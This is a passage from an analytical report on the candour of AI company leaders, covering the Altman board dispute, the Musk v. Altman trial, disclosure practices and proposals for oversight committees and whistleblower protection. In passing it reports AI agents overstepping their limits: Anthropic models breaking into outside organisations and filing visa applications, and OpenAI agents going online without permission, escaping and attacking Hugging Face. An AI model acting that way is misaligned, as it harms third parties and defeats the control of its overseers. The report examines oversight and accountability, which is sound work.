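OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she had reasons to help his case. But Toner, who has no such tie to him, had made a similar claim on a podcast in 2024, saying that the directors learned of ChatGPT from Twitter.

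OpenAI had expected a modest research preview, built on a type of model already available to developers. Altman may have thought the launch was too small to mention. That would be an error of judgement, though a board that exists to oversee the release of AI could reasonably expect to hear about a public chatbot.

Altman is also accused of misrepresenting directors to one another. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. She has said that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. Sutskever also objected to the article. He testified that he had found it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported asking her to leave. The dispute is therefore about what Altman told the other directors, not whether he was entitled to want her gone.

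While negotiating his return to OpenAI, Sam Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023). This was the closest he came to admitting that he had done so. Bloomberg attributed its account of these private talks to unnamed people familiar with them. The offer is also weaker evidence than an admission in court, because people negotiating sometimes offer to apologise for things they don't believe they did.

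Murati made a similar complaint about Altman's dealings with executives. Khaleej Times reported that she was concerned about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Sutskever gave an example under oath, saying that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. A chief executive who changes his mind, or who hates to disappoint people, might do this without intending to deceive anyone.

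But Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings, according to CNA's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. Murati herself said that her criticism was entirely about management. She had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and she pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. A memo she wrote to him in September 2022, which became public at the trial, had little to do with his honesty. It complained of "chaos and churn" and of trying to do everything at once.

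### How well the directors checked

Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He turned it into a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He confirmed under oath that he had held this view and had thought the directors should dismiss Altman.

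The memo is valuable, but much of it is second-hand. Sutskever said that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He wrote that Y Combinator, a start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive, and he didn't check it with Lightcap. He also didn't ask Brockman about a similar claim concerning Brockman's old job, and said it hadn't occurred to him to do so.

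The memo suggested people the directors might interview. Sutskever did not know whether the directors had followed up, and he recalled no discussion with them about it. He called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said he had not, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

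He had not shown Altman the memo because he feared that Altman would "find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions about removing Altman. The fear was understandable, since he was accusing his own boss, but it meant that nobody put the specific charges to Altman before the directors acted on them.

Several witnesses have competing interests. Sutskever and Murati both now run AI companies. But Sutskever still has a financial interest in OpenAI that has grown since he left, and he thought that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Financially, he had at least as much reason to protect Altman as to attack him. This makes his testimony more credible, though what he heard from others is still hearsay.

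In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on more internal memos and described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) mentions memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Amodei's memos may show what he thought at the time, but he is now one of Altman's main competitors, so it is worth looking for the underlying documents.

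### What the law firm concluded

In December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine Sam Altman's removal. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary and announced that Altman would rejoin the board. The company didn't publish the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted.

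WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had led to Altman's removal. According to the summary, the old board acted within its discretion but hurried, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Bret Taylor, the new chair, said the old directors had acted in good faith.

The published summary of WilmerHale's review contains no finding that Altman had been candid, though his supporters sometimes treat the review as an acquittal. The firm concluded that the board's announcement "accurately recounted" its decision and its reasons. This conclusion establishes that the directors removed him because they believed he had not been candid, but not whether they were right. The firm also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which is compatible with some of the complaints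 being true.

WilmerHale also found that concerns about product safety had not caused the removal. The allegations about skipped safety reviews need not contradict this, because the directors were probably objecting to what Altman told them about the reviews and did not necessarily think that the models were dangerous.

The special committee consisted of Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Both had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and Altman had insisted on directors who would work with him. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence. But in the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said people inside the company felt things were "covered up or deliberately not documented". OpenAI could address much of this concern by publishing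 the findings on each allegation, with names and trade secrets removed.

### Altman's answers in Musk v. Altman

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now controls its rival xAI, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose and wanted the court to remove them. He presented himself as a defender of AI safety. OpenAI replied that he had been content for it to be for-profit as long as he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

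Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, made Altman's honesty central to the case and cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said that Altman misled or lied to others. OpenAI's lead lawyer called this approach "character assassination". When Molo asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman said "I think so". He later testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Altman did not accept that the old board had fired him for lying, and attributed his removal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that he repeatedly said he had not seen his former colleagues' testimony.

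Molo also asked Altman about money at the trial, and Altman admitted that he has an indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator's investment, according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*. In May 2023 he had told a Senate committee that he had no equity in the company. That answer may have been literally true of shares in his own name. But the senator had just asked whether he made a lot of money, so a fully candid witness would have mentioned the indirect stake too, unless it was too small to matter.

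Altman also has stakes worth billions of dollars in companies that do business with OpenAI. Molo highlighted the payments company Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman said he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. Taylor testified that Altman had sent a note listing his conflicts before the board updated its policy.

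But Taylor joined only after the removal, so he can't say what the old board knew. Toner has claimed that Altman never told the old directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI ended that arrangement in 2024. It said his ownership had been temporary and he had no financial interest in the fund. If so, he may have had little to gain by hiding his ownership, but the directors still needed to know about it to judge how independent he was.

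On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors in Musk's case against OpenAI found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal (Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026)). Neither the jury nor the judge had to decide whether Altman was honest, so the verdict did not resolve the accusations against him.

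### Silence from former staff

Former employees are among the few people who can tell outsiders that a company has hidden something. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Those who signed also could not reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

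Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision allowing it, but should have. Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that carried Altman's signature and gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. OpenAI apologised, dropped the terms and released most former staff from them.

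The provision therefore undoubtedly existed, but Altman may not have known about it. Executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, and his denial could be sincere. Under the recklessness standard that British regulators applied to Jes Staley, it would matter that Altman made the denial in public and could have asked his lawyers first.

Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. He said the company was removing them, signatories could say they had signed, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic, too, admitted the practice only after a public accusation. Nobody appears to have accused it of threatening equity that staff had already earned.

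In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. They said the company had fired them for warning about the dangers of AI, and that the dismissals would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety warnings (CNA, *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings*, 2026).

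Both sides could be partly right, because someone can break a confidentiality rule to give a warning. An outside investigator would want to know what the three disclosed and to whom, whether they had first raised their concerns internally, and how OpenAI had treated other staff who broke the same rule.

### OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal

OpenAI's candour towards governments matters as much as its candour towards its own directors. It delayed telling Australia about an incident involving the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Any time OpenAI took to discover the incident reflects on its monitoring, as with the attack on Hugging Face, but any delay after that concerns its candour, even if it was looking for a complete explanation. Officials responsible for a health service can use a preliminary warning to start checking their own systems, so they shouldn't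 have to wait for the final report.

### Anthropic's test incidents and its pledge to pause

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations* (2026) reported that the break-ins happened during badly configured cybersecurity tests going back to April. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. By early September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. It has also disclosed that its agents filed visa applications.

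Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing these incidents itself. But it announced the first three more than two months after the earliest test, and soon after a competitor's accident had made the subject front-page news. Developers would show more candour by telling each affected organisation as soon as they identify it, whatever they later publish. The same issue arises with the immigration officials who may have spent time on the visa applications or made decisions about them.

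In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe. A new version took effect in February 2026, and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic changed its mind openly, by publishing the new policy. This would be a lapse of candour only if its leaders had never intended to keep the pledge, or kept citing it after deciding to drop it. Critics can still fairly object that people took jobs at Anthropic, or trusted it more than its rivals, because of a promise it later withdrew. That objection is about reliability rather than candour, but it may matter just as much to someone deciding whether to believe the next promise.

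### Google, Meta and xAI

Google confirmed an incident of its own in 2026 only after a press report. Google may already have told its directors and the affected organisations, but a board in this position should ask when it would have learned of the incident without the press report.

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. The card appeared about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. That may have been accurate, but anyone could use the model before the card appeared. This looks more like late reporting than an attempt to hide a known danger.

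Meta also disclosed an incident, which counts in its favour, but an earlier case reflects less well on it. In April 2025 it advertised a Llama 4 model's high score on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one Meta released. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, so it arguably said nothing false, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions.

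Reuters forced another disclosure in August 2025, when it reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said that those passages were wrong and removed them. Staff had written and approved the rules, so the company already knew about them, but the public learned of them only from journalists.

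xAI, now part of SpaceX, has released less about its safety work than OpenAI or Anthropic. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that it had missed the deadline, and the new version appeared in August. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card only the following month.

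xAI has explained some of its failures quickly. When Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025, xAI said within days that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. It began publishing those instructions. Two months later Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI apologised and described the faulty update. In both cases users had already seen the messages on X, so the company could hardly have kept them secret. These incidents say little about whether xAI would report a failure that only its own engineers could see.

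At the Musk trial, OpenAI's lawyers got a former employee, Rosie Campbell, to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. TechCrunch reported that she called this her "speculative opinion". Her answer is not evidence about whether Musk is candid with SpaceX's directors.

### The items graded

In the table, "admitted" means the person or company accepts the fact, "sworn" means a witness testified to it, and "documented" means a published text or company document shows it. "Alleged" covers claims that nobody has made under oath. "Disputed" means the person or company denies the claim or what critics infer from it. The last column gives the most plausible explanations.

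| Item | Grade | Nature of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review | Sworn; disputed | Lack of candour or misunderstanding |
| Altman overstated which GPT-4 additions had safety approval | Alleged | Lack of candour or error |
| Altman did not tell directors about the GPT-4 test in India | Alleged | Lack of candour |
| OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling its board | Sworn | Lack of candour or misjudged importance |
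| Altman misrepresented directors' views to one another | Alleged, with a reported offer to apologise | Lack of candour |
| Altman gave executives conflicting accounts | Sworn; disputed | Lack of candour or poor management |
| Altman did not mention his indirect stake to the Senate | Stake admitted; intent to mislead disputed | Incomplete answer |
| Altman did not tell the old board that he owned the Startup Fund | Alleged | Lack of candour or oversight |
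| OpenAI could cancel departing staff's vested equity | Documented and admitted; Altman's knowledge disputed | Pressure to stay silent |
| OpenAI dismissed three researchers for safety warnings | Alleged; disputed | Retaliation or breach of confidentiality |
| OpenAI was late to tell Australia about the Medicare portal | Alleged | Slow detection or lack of candour |
| Anthropic used non-disparagement terms | Admitted | Pressure to stay silent |
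| Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests | Admitted | Faulty tests; slow detection or late disclosure |
| Anthropic's agents filed visa applications | Admitted | Failure of control |
| Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Documented | Changed policy |
| Google confirmed an incident after a press report | Admitted | Late public disclosure |
| Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card late | Documented | Late report |
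| Meta advertised the score of a model it had not released | Documented; criticism partly disputed | Incomplete disclosure |
| Meta's guidelines allowed sensual chats with children | Documented and admitted | Bad policy, disclosed by the press |
| xAI missed its own deadline for a safety framework | Documented | Broken commitment |

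## The argument for excluding leaders with a poor record of candour

Suppose a government or a company is filling a seat on a body that oversees AI safety. One candidate runs a frontier developer and has a record of keeping facts from his own board. The argument for leaving him out has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety overseers depend on facts they cannot check for themselves.
2. A member who withholds facts does the body more damage than an empty seat would.
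3. A record of withholding facts is evidence that a person will do it again.
4. Equally able people with better records are available.
5. Therefore, leaders with a poor record of candour should not hold oversight seats.

The argument doesn't require anyone to be sure that the candidate will conceal something. In the invented screening example, a flagged candidate had a 16% chance of concealing a serious risk and a cleared candidate had a 2% chance. If the two would be equally useful, the appointing body should choose the cleared one. If the flagged candidate would be more useful, his extra usefulness *u* has to outweigh the extra expected damage, where *d* is the damage from one concealment:

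*u* > (0.16 − 0.02) × *d* = 0.14*d*

The candidate's special knowledge must therefore be worth more than 14% of the harm a concealment would do. Few candidates could meet that standard on a committee that can halt a dangerous release, but many could on a board that writes voluntary guidelines.

### Who has argued for and against exclusion

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised OpenAI since 2019, has come closest to making this argument in print. In *What should we learn from OpenAI's mistakes and broken promises?* he objected to Sam Altman's seat on the Homeland Security board, complaining that the secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had "personally courted" Altman when most of the worrying facts about him were already public. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* he argued that candour matters for safety because the nonprofit's directors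 have to deal with anything very dangerous that OpenAI develops, and he did not see how they could do so if they couldn't trust Altman.

Marcus has since demanded more. In September 2026, after a series of escapes by OpenAI's agents, he suggested something like receivership, in which an outsider runs a company until it has fixed its main problems (*Pause OpenAI, now*, Marcus, 2026). He wrote that he would not trust OpenAI unless it replaced both Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. Marcus is writing only about OpenAI, so a general rule for all leaders goes further than he does.

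Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman in 2023, reached a similar view from experience. Fortune (2024) reported her allegation that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well they worked. She said that he had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, but that after several years the four directors no longer believed what he told them.

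Some of Altman's colleagues doubted that he should have the final say over very powerful AI. Fortune (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying Altman was not the person "who should have the finger on the button for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, reportedly told staff she was not comfortable with him leading the company to AGI. But she later testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, so she evidently did not think her doubts disqualified him from every senior role.

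Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after Altman's removal, rejected Toner's account in The Economist in 2024. They wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact with the company they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". Marcus replied that they had avoided the question of candour and had mostly rebutted the claim that an immediate safety problem caused the removal, which the old board never made. In *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, Marcus writes that Swisher, a technology journalist, thought the old directors had no legitimate reason to doubt Altman's candour and called them "a clod of a board".

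None of these three defends giving oversight seats to people who withhold facts. They deny that Altman is such a person.

### Whether auditors make trust unnecessary

Directors have less need to rely on a chief executive's word if outside auditors can test a model, read its logs and interview the staff. Independent evaluators have been working inside OpenAI since November, and the signatories of the White House Accord have promised to hire auditors by the end of December.

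Auditors check only what falls within their scope, which the company usually helps to set. The outside reviews of the Hugging Face attack, for example, did not cover the three early warnings. An auditor also cannot easily discover that an executive chose not to mention something at a meeting.

Good auditors may also be scarce. An earlier version of California's SB 53, which became the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. The enacted text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) contains no such requirement. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators were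 involved with each new model, but a developer could apparently comply by reporting that they were hardly involved.

### What an excluded leader still controls

An unreliable member may be worse than an empty seat, even though he brings knowledge. Colleagues who know his record can treat his claims with caution, but they can't correct for facts they have never heard. He also learns what the others plan to ask and can argue against asking it. If he is the chief executive, his staff may be less frank while he is in the room.

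The more serious difficulty is that a chief executive can withhold facts from a committee without sitting on it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has worked without Altman since September 2024, but it still gets most of its information from the company he runs. Exclusion keeps a leader out of the committee's discussions and votes, but it does little to help the committee find out what it needs to know, which was the main concern about candour.

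### Contested records and interested accusers

The research on finance supports the third premise for people with an established record, but most of what the public knows about AI leaders consists of allegations that they dispute. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that, in a call after Altman's removal in 2023, the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception and he answered, "I can't change my personality". If he did say this, it would be unusually direct support for the premise. But the quote comes from people on the call, and Altman does not recall saying it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*.

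Excluding someone on such evidence without a hearing would be unfair, and would repeat a mistake of the old board, which gave Altman no chance to answer its concerns. The hearing should include written charges and an outside investigator. An official choosing among 30 candidates for an advisory board will not hold a hearing for each of them, and doesn't need to, because nobody is entitled to such a seat. But a hearing becomes necessary once the official gives dishonesty as the reason for a refusal, because other boards will then treat the refusal as a finding of dishonesty.

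A stricter rule would count only findings by courts and regulators. Applied equally to all companies, it would exclude Elon Musk. In July 2026 a federal judge upheld a verdict that Musk had defrauded Twitter investors in 2022, which left up to $2.6 billion in damages at stake (Stan, 2026, *Judge upholds Musk Twitter investor fraud verdict*). While the verdict stands, the rule would keep him off the safety committee that SpaceX has promised under the Accord. It would not exclude Altman, because the court dismissed Musk's case against him as filed too late and never decided whether Altman had been honest.

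That difference depends partly on who sued and when. Investors who lose money often sue, but directors who think an executive has misled them usually resign or dismiss the executive, which produces no court judgment. A rule based only on formal findings would therefore miss most of the conduct that matters to a safety committee.

Competitors can also use accusations for their own ends. In April 2026, Musk's lawyers asked the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board and to remove both him and Brockman as officers of the commercial company (*Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026)). Musk's AI company, xAI, stood to gain from the disruption. OpenAI called the lawsuit a "harassment campaign" meant to slow down a competitor, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Moves To Oust Altman, Brockman In OpenAI Lawsuit*. OpenAI (2026) also told the court that Musk had no standing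 to seek remedies on the nonprofit's behalf and that his complaint had not asked for some of the orders he now wanted.

Musk lost, but he may still have got much of what he wanted. *The Art of War, Elon Musk Edition*, a column in Hindustan Times, judged that he had won with the public by attacking the integrity of a rival for investors, customers and staff. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had also made accusations, urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for alleged anti-competitive behaviour.

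An accusation from a rival should be checked rather than ignored. An appointing body could disregard charges from competitors unless a document or a disinterested witness supports them. Some serious charges would still meet that test. For example, the allegation that Altman misreported the safety approvals for additions to GPT-4 can be checked against the paperwork, whoever raises it.

### Whether anyone else knows enough

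Few people other than a chief executive see the test results, the finances and the pressure from competitors together. This is a good reason for a safety body to hear from chief executives, but a weaker reason to make them members, since the body can question them for a whole day without giving them a vote. OpenAI has also found technically able people for the SSC who are not executives. It could send its chief scientist to a government board instead.

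Leaders with better records of candour may be hard to identify, because a rival with a clean record may have faced less scrutiny than Altman. An appointing body would not necessarily make a safer choice by excluding Altman and appointing an executive whose candour nobody had examined.

The fourth premise is weakest when applied to the chief executive's job. Judging by the staff revolt of November 2023, replacing Altman could have destroyed OpenAI. The argument therefore supports keeping a leader off a committee much more strongly than it supports the change of management that Marcus wants.

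### Which premises carry the dispute

The first premise holds today, though better auditing would weaken it. The third holds on average, and the fourth holds for most committee seats. Altman's critics and defenders could agree on all of this and still disagree about him, because they dispute the unstated premise that he has a poor record of candour. A general argument cannot settle that dispute, and resolving it requires documents, witnesses and a fair hearing.

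The second premise deserves much more attention than it gets. If a leader can do most of the damage from outside the committee, excluding him will achieve less than supporters hope, even if they are right about his character.

### Four possible restrictions

An appointing body doesn't have to choose between full membership and a complete ban. It could adopt any of four restrictions:

| Restriction | What the leader may still do |
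|---|---|
| No chair | Sit, speak and vote, but not run the meetings or set the agenda |
| No vote on one's own company | Sit on the body and vote on everything else |
| No seat | Read papers and attend as an observer, if the members agree |
| Witness only | Answer questions, then leave before the members discuss the answers |

Barring a leader from the chair requires very little evidence, because any competent member can do that job. Barring a leader from voting on their own company requires no evidence about character, since the conflict of interest is reason enough. A record of poor candour could make a difference to the third and fourth restrictions. Of these, "witness only" protects the body more and still lets it use what the leader knows.

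The Homeland Security board that Altman joined in April 2024 had to draft plans for AI-related disruptions to critical services as well as give advice, according to Biometric Update's *DHS forms new board to advise on AI deployments in critical infrastructure*. It had no say over OpenAI's releases. The first two restrictions would have changed little, except that he might have sat out the board's recommendations to AI developers.

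The case for denying Altman a seat was weak at the time. Mayorkas could have read the old board's one-sentence complaint and a summary of a law firm's review that found Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Toner made her detailed allegations a month later, and Murati testified two years later. Marcus could fairly reply that Altman's conflicts of interest were already public at the time of the appointment. Mayorkas should probably have asked Altman about the removal before seating him, and could have asked OpenAI to send someone else if the answers were poor. It is hard to justify more than that for an advisory board with 21 other members.

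OpenAI put Altman on its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, the same day that Toner's allegations came out. The arrangement it announced satisfied the first restriction, because Taylor chaired the committee. It failed the second completely, because every question before the committee concerned Altman's own company. If a committee oversees only one developer, a member barred from voting on that developer can't vote on any of the committee's business.

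Altman should not have had that seat even if he were completely candid, because no one can independently review his own decisions. The ordinary rules of independence were enough to exclude him, so anyone who argued for his removal on grounds of character was making a much harder case than necessary.

After the law firm WilmerHale reported in 2024, OpenAI's directors said they had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders (OpenAI). The company published only a summary of the review. According to the New Yorker's article, as Mowshowitz quotes it, directors heard the findings in oral briefings. Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board after his return had received them, but an unnamed person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie", and some directors thought doubts about the review might make another investigation necessary. Mowshowitz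 calls the investigation "mostly fake", while Taylor and Summers have defended it as an extensive review by a respected firm, with dozens of interviews.

A body outside the company can ask to read the findings of such a review in confidence, and shouldn't assume that the review either cleared the executive or covered up wrongdoing. The executive usually can't publish the findings himself, so the body shouldn't automatically hold their secrecy against him, but he can ask the company to share them. If he refuses to ask, the body has a reasonable ground for choosing someone else. If he asks and the company refuses, the doubt remains, and it would be sensible to involve him only as a witness until it is resolved.

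Suppose an executive tells a safety committee that a model passed a test but does not mention that it failed a second run. A week later, before anyone asks, she admits the omission and hands over the results. A rule that counts every admitted lapse would exclude her, while a colleague who never disclosed the same failure would keep his seat.

The penalties need to make honesty the better choice. Suppose an executive loses her vote for one year if she admits a lapse and for ten years if someone else discovers it. She is better off admitting it if the chance of discovery is above 10%. If she also lost her vote for ten years after admitting it, she would never gain by doing so. The committee should therefore let an executive who admits a lapse keep her seat, perhaps without the chair for a while, and check her next few reports more closely. She would deserve less credit if she confessed because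 a journalist was about to publish the story.

### Giving staff a way around the chief executive

Even some of Altman's harshest critics have asked for less than his exclusion. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus called for outside review so that Altman would not decide alone whether to release a dangerous model. Altman similarly told Axios in April 2026 that nobody should have to rely on one person's judgement for every decision, according to The Western Journal's *Top Tech CEO Gives Anything But Straight Answer*.

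Direct contact between staff and directors addresses the weakness in exclusion by giving directors a second source of facts. It apparently worked by accident at OpenAI, when an employee told a director about the GPT-4 test in India. A company could make this routine by having the safety committee meet technical staff several times a year without executives present. OpenAI has also had an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors since 2024, though it did not specify in its announcement who reads the reports.

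Such arrangements work only if executives respect them. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, a former OpenAI researcher claimed that Altman tended to set up structures that constrained him "on paper" and later get around them. Altman has testified that he does not believe he misled people in business. Either way, a right of access is safer in a contract or a statute than in a policy that management can rewrite.

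### What SB 53 does for whistleblowers

California's SB 53 puts some of this into law. A large developer must let certain employees report dangers anonymously and must update those who do every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses, so a chief executive accused of hiding a failed test would have no right to see the report.

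The law also helps employees who sue over retaliation. They must show that a protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to their dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. This could matter a great deal in a dispute like the one over the three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, if their disclosures qualified. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety warnings.

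Many disclosures would not qualify. The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe either that the company has broken the Act or that it poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or their superiors and colleagues with authority to investigate. A warning to a journalist therefore falls outside the section, and a private conversation with a single director might too.

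Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that these conditions will deter people with reasonable concerns and make lawsuits long and expensive. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, legislators also weakened the bill late in the process by removing contractors from the whistleblower protections and cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Luskin prefers the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley proposed in 2025. It would cover contractors and former employees, and require only a good-faith report of a possible violation or security vulnerability. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the special category who report violations of California's AI law.

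Quarterly reports may reach a safety committee too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about six weeks after an internal team first saw agents going online without permission, so directors might have read an employee's warning only after the attack was over. The law also entitles only the developer's own directors to the reports. Paul Christiano sits on the SSC but is only an observer on the company's board, so the law does not guarantee that he sees them. A developer could fix both problems by voluntarily sending each report to its safety committee within days.

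### Written certification by executives

Since 2002, American law has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. An AI developer could require its leaders to sign similar certificates about unresolved safety objections before each major release.

Signing a certificate makes it harder for an executive to claim later that a fact seemed too minor to mention, and gives a careful executive a reason to ask the staff, though it will not stop someone determined to lie. The certificate would be more useful if the heads of the safety and security teams each signed their own and sent it straight to the committee. An executive who wanted to hide a failed test would then need several other people to sign false statements, and the directors could start their questions wherever the certificates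 disagreed.

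## Who should decide how much AI risk to accept

Arguments about who should control AI risk usually combine three questions:

- How large is the risk?
- How much risk is acceptable?
- Who may order a developer to stop?

The person best able to estimate a risk may have no right to decide how much of it others should accept. An engineer may know better than anyone how likely a dam is to fail, but that doesn't entitle her to decide how much danger the town below should live with.

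### A model just below the danger line

Suppose a developer's rules require extra safeguards before it releases any model that can break into a well-defended company network in at least 20% of attempts. Its new model succeeds in 9 of 50 attempts, or 18%. A rival plans to release a similar model in two weeks.

The size of the risk is a technical matter, and 50 attempts are too few to estimate it precisely. The model's true success rate could plausibly be from 10% to 31%. If it is 18%, the testers would need about 1,400 attempts to be reasonably sure that it is under 20%. Suppose those attempts would take six weeks.

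More testing cannot show whether waiting is worth the cost, because that also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose that releasing a model now, instead of in six weeks, adds a 0.5% chance of an attack that costs outsiders $20 billion, which is an expected loss of $100 million. Waiting would cost the developer $60 million in profit and its customers another $20 million, so waiting is slightly better for everyone combined. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, the same estimate of the risk gives it an expected loss of only $10 million, and it does better by releasing now.

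Ordering one developer to stop may prevent little harm if a rival releases its model anyway, because attackers can use the rival's model instead. An order that covered both companies would prevent much more.

In other industries, public bodies often decide how much risk is acceptable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most a hazardous industry should impose on any member of the public. Christiano's 4% estimate for an irreversible loss of control over AI in the next year is 400 times as high. The comparison is rough, because his number is a subjective belief about the whole industry and he thinks such an event could kill most people but wouldn't necessarily do so. He doesn't say what level of risk would be acceptable.

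Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is no more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would find this out.

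### Company leaders under their own boards

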